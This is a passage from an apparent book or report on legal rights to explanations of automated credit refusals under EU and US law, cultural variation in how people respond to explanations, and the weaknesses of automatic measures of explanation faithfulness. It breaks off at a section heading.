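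The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data D&B had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse D&B from providing it. The ruling requires a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy it. The Court also required the explanation to be concise and easy to understand, and how easy it is to understand depends on the reader as well as the model.

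Handing over the algorithm would not have been enough because, according to the Court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Under the GDPR, the company would still owe an explanation to someone who had the whole formula, even though a realist might say that person already had the explanation of every refusal.

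The Court based this conclusion on the purpose of the information. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a human intervene in an automated decision, to express their point of view and to contest the result, and they cannot exercise these rights effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. In van Fraassen's terms, the Court left the contrast class open but settled the relevance relation: a fact belongs in the explanation if it helps the person respond to the decision.

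The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court left this kind of explanation optional and did not choose among the many counterfactuals that might be true of her. It also required D&B to explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal, and why that result differed from the one it had sent her. Telling her that she would have got the contract with a different address would not have explained that difference.

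The Vienna court's expert had wanted D&B to disclose far more, including the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. If someone with the same data had received a different score, the account would be wrong.

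The Court did not adopt the list. It noted that another part of Article 15 lets people check whether their personal data are correct. However, a person can check an address much more easily than a company's claim about how it used that address. The ruling gives CK a right to a faithful explanation but no way to tell whether she has received one.

A data protection authority or a court can do some of that checking. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

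### The US duty to state the principal reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, guidance from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's warning that it is "insufficient" to say that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Either statement may be true, but it explains no more than saying that an algorithm rejected the application.

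US law is as strict about the accuracy and completeness of a lender's reasons as a realist could want. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, sets out the requirements in its official commentary. *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must say so, even if no one can see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

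The commentary also specifies which process the reasons must describe. Some lenders calculate a score first and then have an employee review the applications that pass. If the employee refuses one, the reasons have to come from the employee's review, even if the score used the same factors. With Canada's visa system, someone might mistakenly explain the decision tree when an officer had made the refusal. A lender that followed the commentary's rule could not make that kind of mistake.

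Why a credit score is low and why a lender refused credit are different questions, and US law treats them separately, so the same refusal can require two different lists. Under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Under the CFPB's commentary, disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

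The duty does much less to help the applicant act on the answer. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can cite "length of residence" in a letter without saying that the period was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The lender discussed earlier refuses anyone with a low income or high debt. Attribution methods gave conflicting measures of how much each fact mattered, but US law seems to settle what the refusal letter must contain. Under the commentary, a lender must disclose any single factor that leads to automatic refusal, so an applicant with both a low income and high debt should get a letter that names both. But the letter could list just "income" and "debt", without explaining that either one is enough for refusal. The applicant might pay off the debt, apply again and be refused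 because of income.

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on reasons for credit refusals that involve complex algorithms. The later one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), warned lenders not to tick a reason on Regulation B's sample form unless it accurately described why they had refused the applicant. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from Regulation B itself, which the circulars only interpreted.

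A larger revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it left the duty to give reasons unchanged but narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and eliminated the "effects test". Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group without a good business reason, even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. On 29 October two organisations sued to reverse all three changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

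The loss of the effects test matters for explanations because the test gave people a reason to compare how decisions affect different groups, which a letter about one loan cannot show. Smart and Kasirzadeh's rejected candidate faced the same limit. She could learn that a career gap had lowered her score, but not that women as a group lost ten times as much as men. Unless the lawsuit succeeds, people will have to find a reason to compare groups in other laws.

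### Two lawful reasons for one refusal

The duty to disclose the principal reasons assumes that someone can tell which reasons are principal. The CFPB's commentary describes two ways to find out when a lender uses a scoring system that awards points for each factor. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The other is to compare them with the average among all applicants. In either case the lender reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. If *s*<sub>j</sub> is the applicant's points for factor *j* and *m*<sub>j</sub> is the average for the comparison group, the shortfall is

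$$d_j=m_j-s_j$$

Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. Applicants the lender barely approved average 35 and 40, and all applicants average 40 and 55.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall from barely approved applicants | Shortfall from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 − 20 = 15 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Credit history | 30 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 55 − 30 = 25 |

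The first comparison makes income the main reason for the refusal, and the second makes it credit history. Both methods appear in the official commentary, and both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines. In a system that adds up points, the applicant's shortfall on a feature is that feature's Shapley value with its sign reversed, provided that the comparison group supplies the values for the features left out. US regulators faced the problem of choosing a baseline long before XAI researchers did, and they allowed two.

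Neither comparison shows which factor the applicant should work on. If the pass mark is 75, the applicant's total of 50 is 25 points short, and a point for income counts as much as a point for history. An applicant who read "income" and raised that score to 35, the average for barely approved applicants, would total 65 and still be refused. To pass by changing only one factor, the applicant would have to raise income to 45 points or history to 55. Which is easier depends on the applicant's circumstances, and the scoring system has no information about those.

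A lender that uses only two factors would probably name both, so their order would hardly matter. If a lender uses 50 factors and has room to name four, the choice of comparison can determine which four the applicant is told. The rule against leaving out a principal reason does not settle which comparison to use, because whether a factor is principal depends on the comparison.

The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. This standard is workable for a points system, but a neural network awards no points for income or history. The lender first has to divide the output among the features, and Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods for doing this often give conflicting results. It is therefore unclear what a lender's results would have to be similar to. A regulator could remove much of the lender's freedom by requiring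 everyone to use one method, but US regulators have chosen not to.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system significantly affects a person. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

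agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out two practical features of this right. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, and not on the company that developed it. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the GDPR's rules concern decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank could not avoid Article 86 by having a loan officer sign off each score.

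The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows as unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but its new version of Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not change it.

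But the right may have little effect for now. The rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that section applies. Section 2 requires the developer to supply instructions, and a bank may need these to explain the system's role.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in use from Article 86, possibly for years. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply in any case.) A court might reject that reading, because it would leave Article 86 with nothing to apply to when it took effect in August 2026. The European Union justifies the exemption mostly as a way to let companies keep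 selling an approved design without new certification, which has little to do with a refused applicant. For someone refused credit by an automated system in late 2026, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

Even when Article 86 applies in full, the phrase "the main elements of the decision" will need interpreting, because the Act does not specify how to tell which elements are the main ones. The phrase "principal reasons" raises the same difficulty.

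### When the lender chooses the reason

The people who choose among these true statements usually work for the lender. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that in both the old American letters and the newer counterfactuals, lenders pick out a few features and withhold the rest. Such explanations appeal to companies partly because a lender can provide them while keeping its model secret and as complex as it likes.

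Barocas and colleagues argue that these explanations are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant might raise their income by changing jobs, but that would reset the number of years with their employer, which the model may also use. Another is that the model will not have changed when the applicant reapplies. If the lender has retrained it, the applicant may have spent a year meeting a condition that no longer applies.

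A third assumption is that the data alone can show how to compare a change in one feature with a change in another. Suppose an applicant earns $30,000, has a credit history of 20 years, and could get the loan with either $6,000 more income or two more years of history. To name the "closest" change, the lender needs a common scale. If it divides each change by the feature's typical spread among customers, say $20,000 and five years, the distances are

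$$\text{income: }\frac{6{,}000}{20{,}000}=0.3\qquad\text{history: }\frac{2}{5}=0.4$$

Income is closer on one scale. If the lender instead measures each change as a percentage of what the applicant has now, history is closer, because it has to rise by only 10% while income has to rise by 20%. Neither scale reflects that the applicant can get two more years of history by waiting but may have no way to earn another $6,000.

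Lenders could tailor their advice better if they learned more about applicants' circumstances, but Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this. Such explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, yet a lender could make them useful only by collecting more information about people's lives and deciding for them which changes are reasonable. Fuller explanations also reveal more of the lender's model, which it may want to hide from competitors and from applicants who would try to game it.

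The freedom to choose an explanation gives the lender power over the applicant, even if nobody at the lender means any harm. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) extend this argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Engineers who debug their own model gain nothing by misleading themselves, so an imperfect explanation is still a useful clue. But a bank and the person it has refused may have conflicting interests. The bank may want to end the matter, protect its model and avoid a lawsuit, while the applicant may want to find grounds for one.

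Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations cannot serve the law's purposes in that situation. There is no agreed correct explanation, so the bank can choose the method, settings and comparison data that suit it. The applicant cannot show that the resulting explanation is wrong, because it is one of many defensible ones. Letting an outside examiner run the model would expose some false claims, but an examiner with that access could investigate the model directly and would hardly need the bank's explanation.

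This is convincing about feature attributions. If a bank reports that income contributed 40% of a refusal, there may be no fact that contradicts it until somebody specifies the baseline. It is less convincing about exact statements. "You would have got the loan with $6,000 more income" is either true or false of the model, and an examiner can check it in seconds. It may also be worth requiring the statement even if the examiner doesn't need it, because the applicant can't run the model and needs to know whether to call the examiner. The interests of the bank and the applicant aren't always opposed, either. A bank loses money when it turns away people who would have repaid, so it also has reason to find mistakes in a file.

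The part of the argument that remains is about cherry-picking, which means choosing whichever of several true explanations best suits the person giving it. The lender did this when it told a woman how much more she needed to earn, but not that it would have approved her as a man. Anyone who tested each of its statements against the model would have found nothing wrong.

It is hard to prove from a single refusal letter that a lender cherry-picked its explanation, because an investigator would need to know which other explanations the lender could have given and why it passed them over. Thousands of letters might show a pattern, for instance that a lender never cites a certain feature even when a different value for it would have changed the outcome. But an honest lender could produce the same pattern unintentionally if its program always cites the smallest change that would have reversed the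 decision. To tell the two apart, the investigator would have to know what procedure for choosing explanations the lender had committed to before it saw the results.

### Why a true counterfactual may not help a challenge

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand decisions, contest them and plan for next time. Counterfactuals are clearly suited to planning, but they are less useful for contesting decisions, because they take the model's rule as given and describe how the *applicant* would have had to differ to get credit. People who contest a decision usually claim that something is wrong with the decision.

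The applicant with 20 points for income and 30 for history might have a low history score because the file includes somebody else's missed payments. "You would have qualified with 25 more points for income" would still be true, but it gives the applicant no hint that the file is wrong and might send them looking for a better-paid job. "You would have qualified with 25 more points for history" is better because it might prompt them to ask what is in their history, but they would still need the record itself.

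An applicant may also challenge the rule itself, arguing that a lender should not consider the age of a car, or that it has set the pass mark too high for small loans. A counterfactual that mentions the car's age can show that the age affected the decision. This may be enough to start an argument, but it gives the applicant no justification to rebut. A history of how the lender developed and tested the rule would be more useful, although it would explain the lender's choice of model rather than the model's output.

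Sometimes people accept the data and the rule but want an exception. A self-employed applicant may have had one bad year because of an illness that is now over. The model has no input for the illness, so no counterfactual about its inputs can mention it. The applicant needs a person who will listen and has the authority to approve the loan anyway. The GDPR provides for this by giving people the right to human intervention and to express their point of view.

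Counterfactuals are most useful when an applicant claims that the model discriminated against them individually. If changing only the applicant's recorded sex would change the decision, that is excellent evidence of discrimination. But the lender usually decides which counterfactuals to disclose, and it is unlikely to volunteer this one. The applicant therefore needs a right to choose which counterfactuals the lender must test, separate from the right to receive an answer.

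### What could limit the lender's choice

A regulator could respond by prescribing the method. If US law allowed only the comparison with barely approved applicants, the lender in the example would have to name income, and an inspector with the scores could check that it had. Explanations would then have a legal ground truth, as tax bills do. Letters from different lenders would be comparable, and lenders would have less room to cherry-pick.

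The prescription would need to be very detailed. The CFPB's commentary lets lenders calculate the averages either when they develop the system or while they use it. If barely approved applicants had averaged 30 for income and 45 for history during development, the shortfalls would be 10 and 15, and the main reason would change from income to history even though the method stayed the same. Lenders could also choose which model to use, and equally accurate models can have different explanations. Above all, a prescribed method would make an answer legally correct, but some applicants might be asking a different question. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring lenders to report both comparisons and how many points short the applicant was.

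Access for auditors addresses a different weakness, that applicants can't check what lenders tell them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has already provided for limited access by requiring a company that relies on trade secrecy to show its information to an authority or a court. The European Union's amended AI Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about AI systems through the authorities that supervise the market. Documents are a poor substitute for running the model. An auditor who can run it can test whether changing an applicant's recorded sex changes the decision, check whether the income stated in the letter would have been enough, and investigate questions that the lender would rather not answer. Secrecy is a weak objection because the auditor can do this without publishing the model.

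Rudin prefers interpretable models, which would make the audit easier and remove any doubt about whether the explanation was faithful. But the lender would still have to choose which reason to give. The points system in the example is about as interpretable as a model can be, and it still produced two lawful answers. Interpretability helps applicants far more if they can see the model too. If they knew the points and the pass mark, they could work out for themselves which changes would get them approved, rather than hearing only the ones the lender chose to mention. Lenders would object that applicants could game a published model. That worry is fair for information that people can easily misreport, but weaker for bank records.

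The remaining response is to give people a right to have the decision reconsidered, so that less depends on the explanation. Regulation B requires US lenders to give reasons but does not require them to reconsider. Colorado will go further. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a state law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Requiring all the data is useful because it prevents the bank from choosing what to show. But a customer may receive hundreds of items with no indication of which ones mattered, so the data are most useful alongside a short list of reasons.

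If an applicant's file includes someone else's missed payments, the lender could remove them and run the system again. The result would be more useful to the applicant than any ranking of factors. If the history score rose from 30 to 60, the total would be 80, above the pass mark of 75, and nobody would need to decide whether income or history had been the main reason for the refusal. If the total stayed below 75, the applicant would at least know that the lender would have refused them even without the mistake.

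Reconsideration can also be a formality. An employee who sees only the score, and whose manager expects them to agree with it, will probably confirm most refusals. A useful review needs a reviewer who can see the file, run the system with corrected data and overrule it. The reviewer should record the reasons for the new decision, since a second refusal will need explaining too.

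## Whether explanations should differ between cultures

US and EU law give refused applicants the same right to reasons whatever their background. Some researchers doubt that the same kind of explanation suits everyone, because people in different countries tend to explain human behaviour differently. One applicant may attribute a refusal to their own finances, and another to the state of the economy.

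Saying that explanations should differ between cultures can mean that people in different cultures *prefer* different explanations, that they *understand* or use different ones well, or that different ones are *justified* for them. Researchers can test the first claim by asking people what they like, and the second by testing what people can work out or decide after reading an explanation. Neither kind of evidence is enough to decide what explanation a lender owes an applicant. That also depends on what is true and what the applicant needs in order to respond.

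Even within one culture, people may not want explanations that would be useful to them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. Giving participants what they preferred would have made their lending decisions worse and probably less fair.

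### Character, circumstances and a fish

The classic comparison, *Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994), found that English-language newspapers put more weight on the criminal's character when explaining crimes, while Chinese-language newspapers put more weight on the circumstances of the same crimes. American and Chinese students also differed in how they saw the causes of social events, but not of physical events. A model's decision is hard to classify as one or the other. A bank's refusal is a social event, but the calculation behind it is more like a physical process, so people may not explain it the way they explain a crime.

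Choi and colleagues reviewed the wider research and found that several kinds of study supported the difference. However, they concluded that people in all cultures commonly explain behaviour by character. East Asians differ mainly in also giving more weight to the context, especially when it obviously limits what a person can do. This suggests that an East Asian applicant might want to hear about circumstances as well as their own record.

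Comparing two countries cannot show that culture causes a difference in how people explain events, since the countries also differ in their politics, institutions and environment. In 1997 Hong and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying students in Hong Kong, who knew both Chinese and Western culture. Some students saw pictures of American icons, such as Mickey Mouse, and others saw Chinese ones, such as the Great Wall. All of them then saw a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, how confident they were that it was leading the others (an internal cause) rather than being chased by them (an external one). The average was 7.22 after the American pictures and 6.28 after the Chinese ones.

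Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, ran six preregistered versions of this experiment with 2,671 people in total and did not reproduce the effect. In the first version, which used the original cultural pictures, the averages were 8.83 and 8.66.

This weakens the case that culture itself produces the difference. It doesn't refute Morris and Peng, because the Hong Kong experiments didn't compare Americans with Chinese people, and Hong Kong has changed a great deal since 1997. The evidence that Americans and East Asians explain behaviour differently on average is therefore better than the evidence about why they do.

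### Who takes part in studies of AI explanations

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, apply this psychology to XAI. They call an explanation internalist if it cites something inside the agent, such as a person's beliefs or the factors a model used, and externalist if it cites something outside, such as social roles, norms or economic conditions. They argue that XAI mostly produces internalist explanations, which may suit people in individualist Western cultures better than the roughly 70% of the world's population who live in collectivist ones.

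To see whether researchers had considered this, Peters and Carman examined 206 studies, published between 2012 and 2022, in which people evaluated explanations of AI decisions. The researchers in 193 of them (93.7%) showed no awareness that cultural differences might limit their results. Only seven studies considered externalist explanations, which cite things like social rules or context, and none compared how people respond to internalist and externalist explanations. Peters and Carman's main suggestion about AI therefore remains a hypothesis, as they acknowledge.

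Ninety-nine of the studies did not report their participants' country or region. The other 107 break down as follows. "Western" refers to the researchers' category of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12% of the world's people.

| Participants | Conclusions limited to the people studied | Broader conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Only Western | 24 | 63 |
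| Only non-Western | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 7 |

Of the 107 studies, 75 (70.1%) extended their conclusions beyond the people they had sampled, and their samples were no more diverse than those of the other studies. This count is harsh, because a single sentence about what "users" or "people" prefer was enough to include a study, so it partly measures how researchers write. The count of studies with only Western participants, 87 of the 107 (81.3%), doesn't have this problem.

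Peters and Carman also checked 34 reviews of such studies and found the same habit in 28. One of their examples is Miller's statement that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. That statement may be true everywhere, but Miller's review did not cover research on cultural differences.

It is less clear what an externalist explanation of a model would look like. A learning program called Wiski told pupils that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" In Peters and Carman's externalist rewrite, the exercise had matched the level of most users at the pupil's level. This is a claim about other pupils, and it could be false even if the original was true. Another of their rewrites changes "ShapeBot knows" to "ShapeBot's task is" but cites the same factors. Designers can change wording like this freely, but if they change the content, they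 have to check it against the model again.

*Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (Okolo, Dell and Vashistha, 2022) found 16 papers on XAI in poorer regions, all from 2019 to 2021. Most concerned India, and few concerned Africa or Latin America. Thirteen papers applied a technical method, always with at least some local data, but only three involved local people, and only one gave a system to its intended users. One team built a model to encourage safe sex among sex workers in five Indian states but had not yet tested it in practice. Local data may make a model more accurate in a region, but they don't show whether people there understand its explanations. *Practitioner Perspectives on Model Explainability in AI for Social Good* (Okolo and Lin, 2024) reports interviews with 12 people who build AI for social good. Most knew about XAI, but many did not use it.

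*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes an earlier study in which community health workers in India widely misread even simple visual explanations of an AI's diagnoses. This is a good reason to test explanations on health workers before relying on them, but it isn't evidence of a cultural difference, because the study had no comparison group elsewhere. In the experiment by Ehsan's group with three robots, people without an AI background and American students of AI also misread the numbers.

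### Experiments that compare countries

Few experiments have compared how people in different countries respond to AI explanations, and the recent ones do not test the difference that Peters and Carman describe. The closest is *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, in which Said, Kang and Potinteu tested a chatbot based on GPT-4 with 297 people in Germany and South Korea, varying the contextual information in its explanations. The Korean participants trusted the chatbot more and had a better experience with it. People trusted it less on disputed topics such as migration than on health or entertainment.

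Said and colleagues also found that country, topic and type of explanation interacted, so the effect of contextual information depended on the country and topic. Their abstract gives neither the size nor the direction of this interaction, so Koreans may have cared more about context, as the older psychology would predict, or less. A sample of 297 is also small for comparing so many combinations.

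*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample of 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read about 12 uses of algorithms, from choosing restaurants to setting priorities for medical care, and rated how likely they were to trust and recommend each one. Half of the descriptions included a sentence of explanation. Overall, the sentence made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.34), although statistically literate people trusted low-stakes algorithms somewhat less without it.

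The differences in trust between countries were small. Trust was lower than in Armenia, the reference country, by 0.21 standard deviations in Japan, 0.14 in the UK and 0.10 in the US. All three countries are highly industrialized, but the pattern doesn't fit a division between East and West. The samples were also uneven, with 326 people from the US and 13 from Turkey, recruited through social media.

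The study provides little evidence about whether explanations work differently across cultures, because Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues did not test whether the effect of the sentence varied by country. The sentences were also poor explanations. One stated that a restaurant app "relies on clustering learning methods" and predicts accurately, which gives no reason for recommending any particular restaurant.

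In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the US, China, Germany and Australia to choose repeatedly between two imaginary AI systems, each with four of 11 ethical qualities. One of the scenarios was a bank loan. Transparency was among the three most popular qualities overall, with privacy and fairness, and preferences varied by country and scenario. But the largest group, 47% of participants, had no particular preference for any quality except responsibility. The experiment measured how much people value transparency compared with other qualities, not which explanation of a refused loan they would want.

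WUN's *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026) announces an experiment in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America that will compare ChatGPT with and without added explanations. It will ask participants about their understanding as well as their trust. For now, it is reasonable to infer that trust in AI varies somewhat between countries and that responses to explanations may too. No experiment yet supports giving a Korean applicant a different kind of explanation from a German one.

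### The applicant's record or local conditions

Suppose a lender scores each applicant's financial record from 0 to 100 and normally approves anyone with at least 60. In districts where more than 5% of recent loans are in default, it requires 70. An applicant in such a district scores 64, so the lender refuses the loan.

The lender could explain that the applicant's record was six points short, or that it has raised its pass mark because of local defaults. These resemble the American and Chinese explanations of a crime, since the first is about the person and the second about the circumstances. Both can be correct because they make different comparisons. The first explains why the applicant was refused when a neighbour with a better record, who scored 72, got a loan. The second explains why the applicant was refused when someone who scored 64 got one in a district with few defaults, where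 the pass mark is lower. The model uses both the score and the district, so an explanation can cite circumstances outside the applicant and still be about the model.

They become rivals if the facts change:

| Applicant and rule | Would a better record have been enough? | Would a district with fewer defaults have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 64, pass mark depends on district | Yes | Yes |
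| Scores 55, pass mark depends on district | Yes | No |
| Scores 64, pass mark is 70 everywhere | Yes | No |

In the last two cases, it would be false to tell the applicant that they would have got the loan if not for conditions in their district, even if people in their culture find such explanations natural. In the last case, the lender might have raised its pass mark everywhere because defaults were rising. That would be an externalist explanation of the *rule*, and checking it would require the lender's records rather than the model. An applicant's culture may affect which of these questions they ask first, but it doesn't change the answers.

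When both explanations are true, leaving one out withholds information the applicant could use to challenge the decision. An applicant who hears only about local conditions may wait for the economy to improve and never check their file for mistakes. One who hears only about their own record will not think to ask whether a lender should hold their neighbours' defaults against them, or whether the districts with the higher pass mark are mostly home to one ethnic group.

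A letter that mentions only the applicant's record could also affect how other people see the applicant. According to research cited in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, people who attribute a crime to the offender's character tend to blame the offender more and to expect another offence. A loan refusal is different from a crime, but the letter might encourage a similar judgement. It could give both reasons in two sentences, and US lenders must already disclose every principal reason.

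### Stereotypes and defaults

Choosing explanations by culture invites stereotyping. Even a real difference between group averages says little about an individual. In the original Hong Kong experiment, the ratings of students who saw Chinese pictures had a standard deviation of 2.51. If those ratings roughly followed a bell curve, the share of these students who rated the fish above the *average* for the American pictures was

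$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{7.22-6.28}{2.51}\right)\approx 0.35$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Anyone who assumed that a student in the Chinese group would favour external causes more than the average student in the American group would have been wrong about a third of the time. A lender would do worse if it had to guess an applicant's culture from a name or a passport.

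Preferences also vary among participants in the same study. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some participants wanted explanations to focus on them rather than compare them with other people, because "everyone has different personal context". Others liked certain comparisons. Eight wanted more statistics, and four thought AI systems should explain less or leave explanations to experts.

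Peters and Carman also worry about stereotypes. They warn that dividing people into individualists and collectivists risks treating everyone in a country as alike, and suggest that researchers measure several aspects of each participant's background and see which, if any, predict a response. That would be better science, but it wouldn't entitle a lender to withhold a reason from someone whose background predicted little interest in it.

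Defenders of cultural adaptation can reply that giving everyone the same explanation isn't neutral either, because a standard version developed by testing mostly on Western participants is already adapted to their culture. Okolo (2023), in *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, adds that XAI mainly benefits specialists such as developers, and that little of the research addresses most of the world's people. These are good reasons to test explanations on far more kinds of people and to change the standard version when they misunderstand it. But they do little to justify sorting applicants by culture, which would replace one untested assumption about what people want with several.

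Much of the adaptation people need does not require sorting them by culture. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends giving patients a plain account, in a local language, of what the system found and why. A lender could similarly let applicants choose the language, the amount of detail, and whether to read about their record or local conditions first. Every version would include both reasons, so an applicant who chose the short one could still challenge either.

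## How to evaluate explanations without an agreed answer

A lender that plans to give every applicant two reasons should test its letters before sending them, and the four views suggest different tests. A realist would check each reason against the model. A pluralist would also calculate which reasons other sound methods produce for the same refusal. A pragmatist would find out whether applicants can do what they want after reading the letter, and someone who takes the social view would find out whether it helps them get the decision reconsidered. These tests are compatible, but researchers seldom run more than one.

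### What people check now

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers, of which 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) looked at the wider literature and found the much lower figure in its title. The two counts aren't directly comparable because they covered different papers, but both indicate that most explanations are published without being tested on people.

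Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly measures plausibility. Twelve had used a quantitative measure, four had run a user study, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Eighteen had chosen their method because it was easy to implement, and ten because rigorous research supported it.

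Even so, 26 of the 34 reported that the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. They may be right, but people who found explanations useful were probably more willing to answer the survey, and many respondents had no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found more than 400 automatic measures of explanation quality in 362 papers and sorted them into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness. But few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score. Only two of the groups had been used on explanations in ordinary language, which is a problem now that language models write so many of them.

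Many researchers still judge explanations by looking at a few examples. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this fails even for an expert, because a heat map that highlights the wrong part of a picture looks the same whether the explanation method is faulty or the model really did use that part. A map that highlights the right part can also mislead, because a faulty method can make a flawed model look sensible.

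### Measures that share a method's assumptions

Many automatic measures are based on changing the input and recording how the output changes. One of them, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), is the average size of the change in the model's output when the features that an explanation ranks highest are randomly altered. A large gap counts in the explanation's favour. Its counterpart, PGU, is calculated in the same way for the features ranked lowest, and a small gap is better.

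Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000, and an applicant earns $18,000. The correct explanation is income. If the program varies the income by up to $5,000, the lender refuses every altered applicant, so PGI is zero, just as it would be for an explanation that named the applicant's height. If it varies the income by up to $20,000, some altered applicants get the loan, but others have negative incomes, and a trained model might give any output for those. Rawal and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation, where PGI separated the right explanation from the wrong one only when the changes were large enough to produce many unrealistic inputs.

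Perturbation measures can also favour methods that make the same assumptions. Suppose an evaluator uses an explanation's importance numbers *I* to predict the model's output for altered copies *n* of the input *x*, and adds up the squared errors:

$$\text{error}=\sum_{n}\Bigl(f(n)-\bigl[f(x)+I\cdot(n-x)\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

The explanation with the smallest error wins. If the copies come from adding random noise to the input, the winner is LIME, because LIME works by finding the numbers that minimize this sum. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the winner becomes the plain gradient. If the evaluator instead makes the copies by replacing some values with average ones, and weights the copies in the right way, the winner is SHAP. Each method is best by definition on its own copies, so its victory is no evidence that it describes the model better. (PGI uses absolute rather than squared changes, so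 Rawal and colleagues regard its match with LIME as close, not exact.)

Counterfactual explanations raise a similar problem. Programs that search for them usually try to keep the change small and realistic, so scoring the results on those same qualities is hardly an independent check. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it.

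Rawal and colleagues also scored explanations made of random numbers on standard datasets, including German loan applications and COMPAS records. A useful measure should rank these explanations last, but PGI and PGU often ranked them particularly well.

### AXE, step by step

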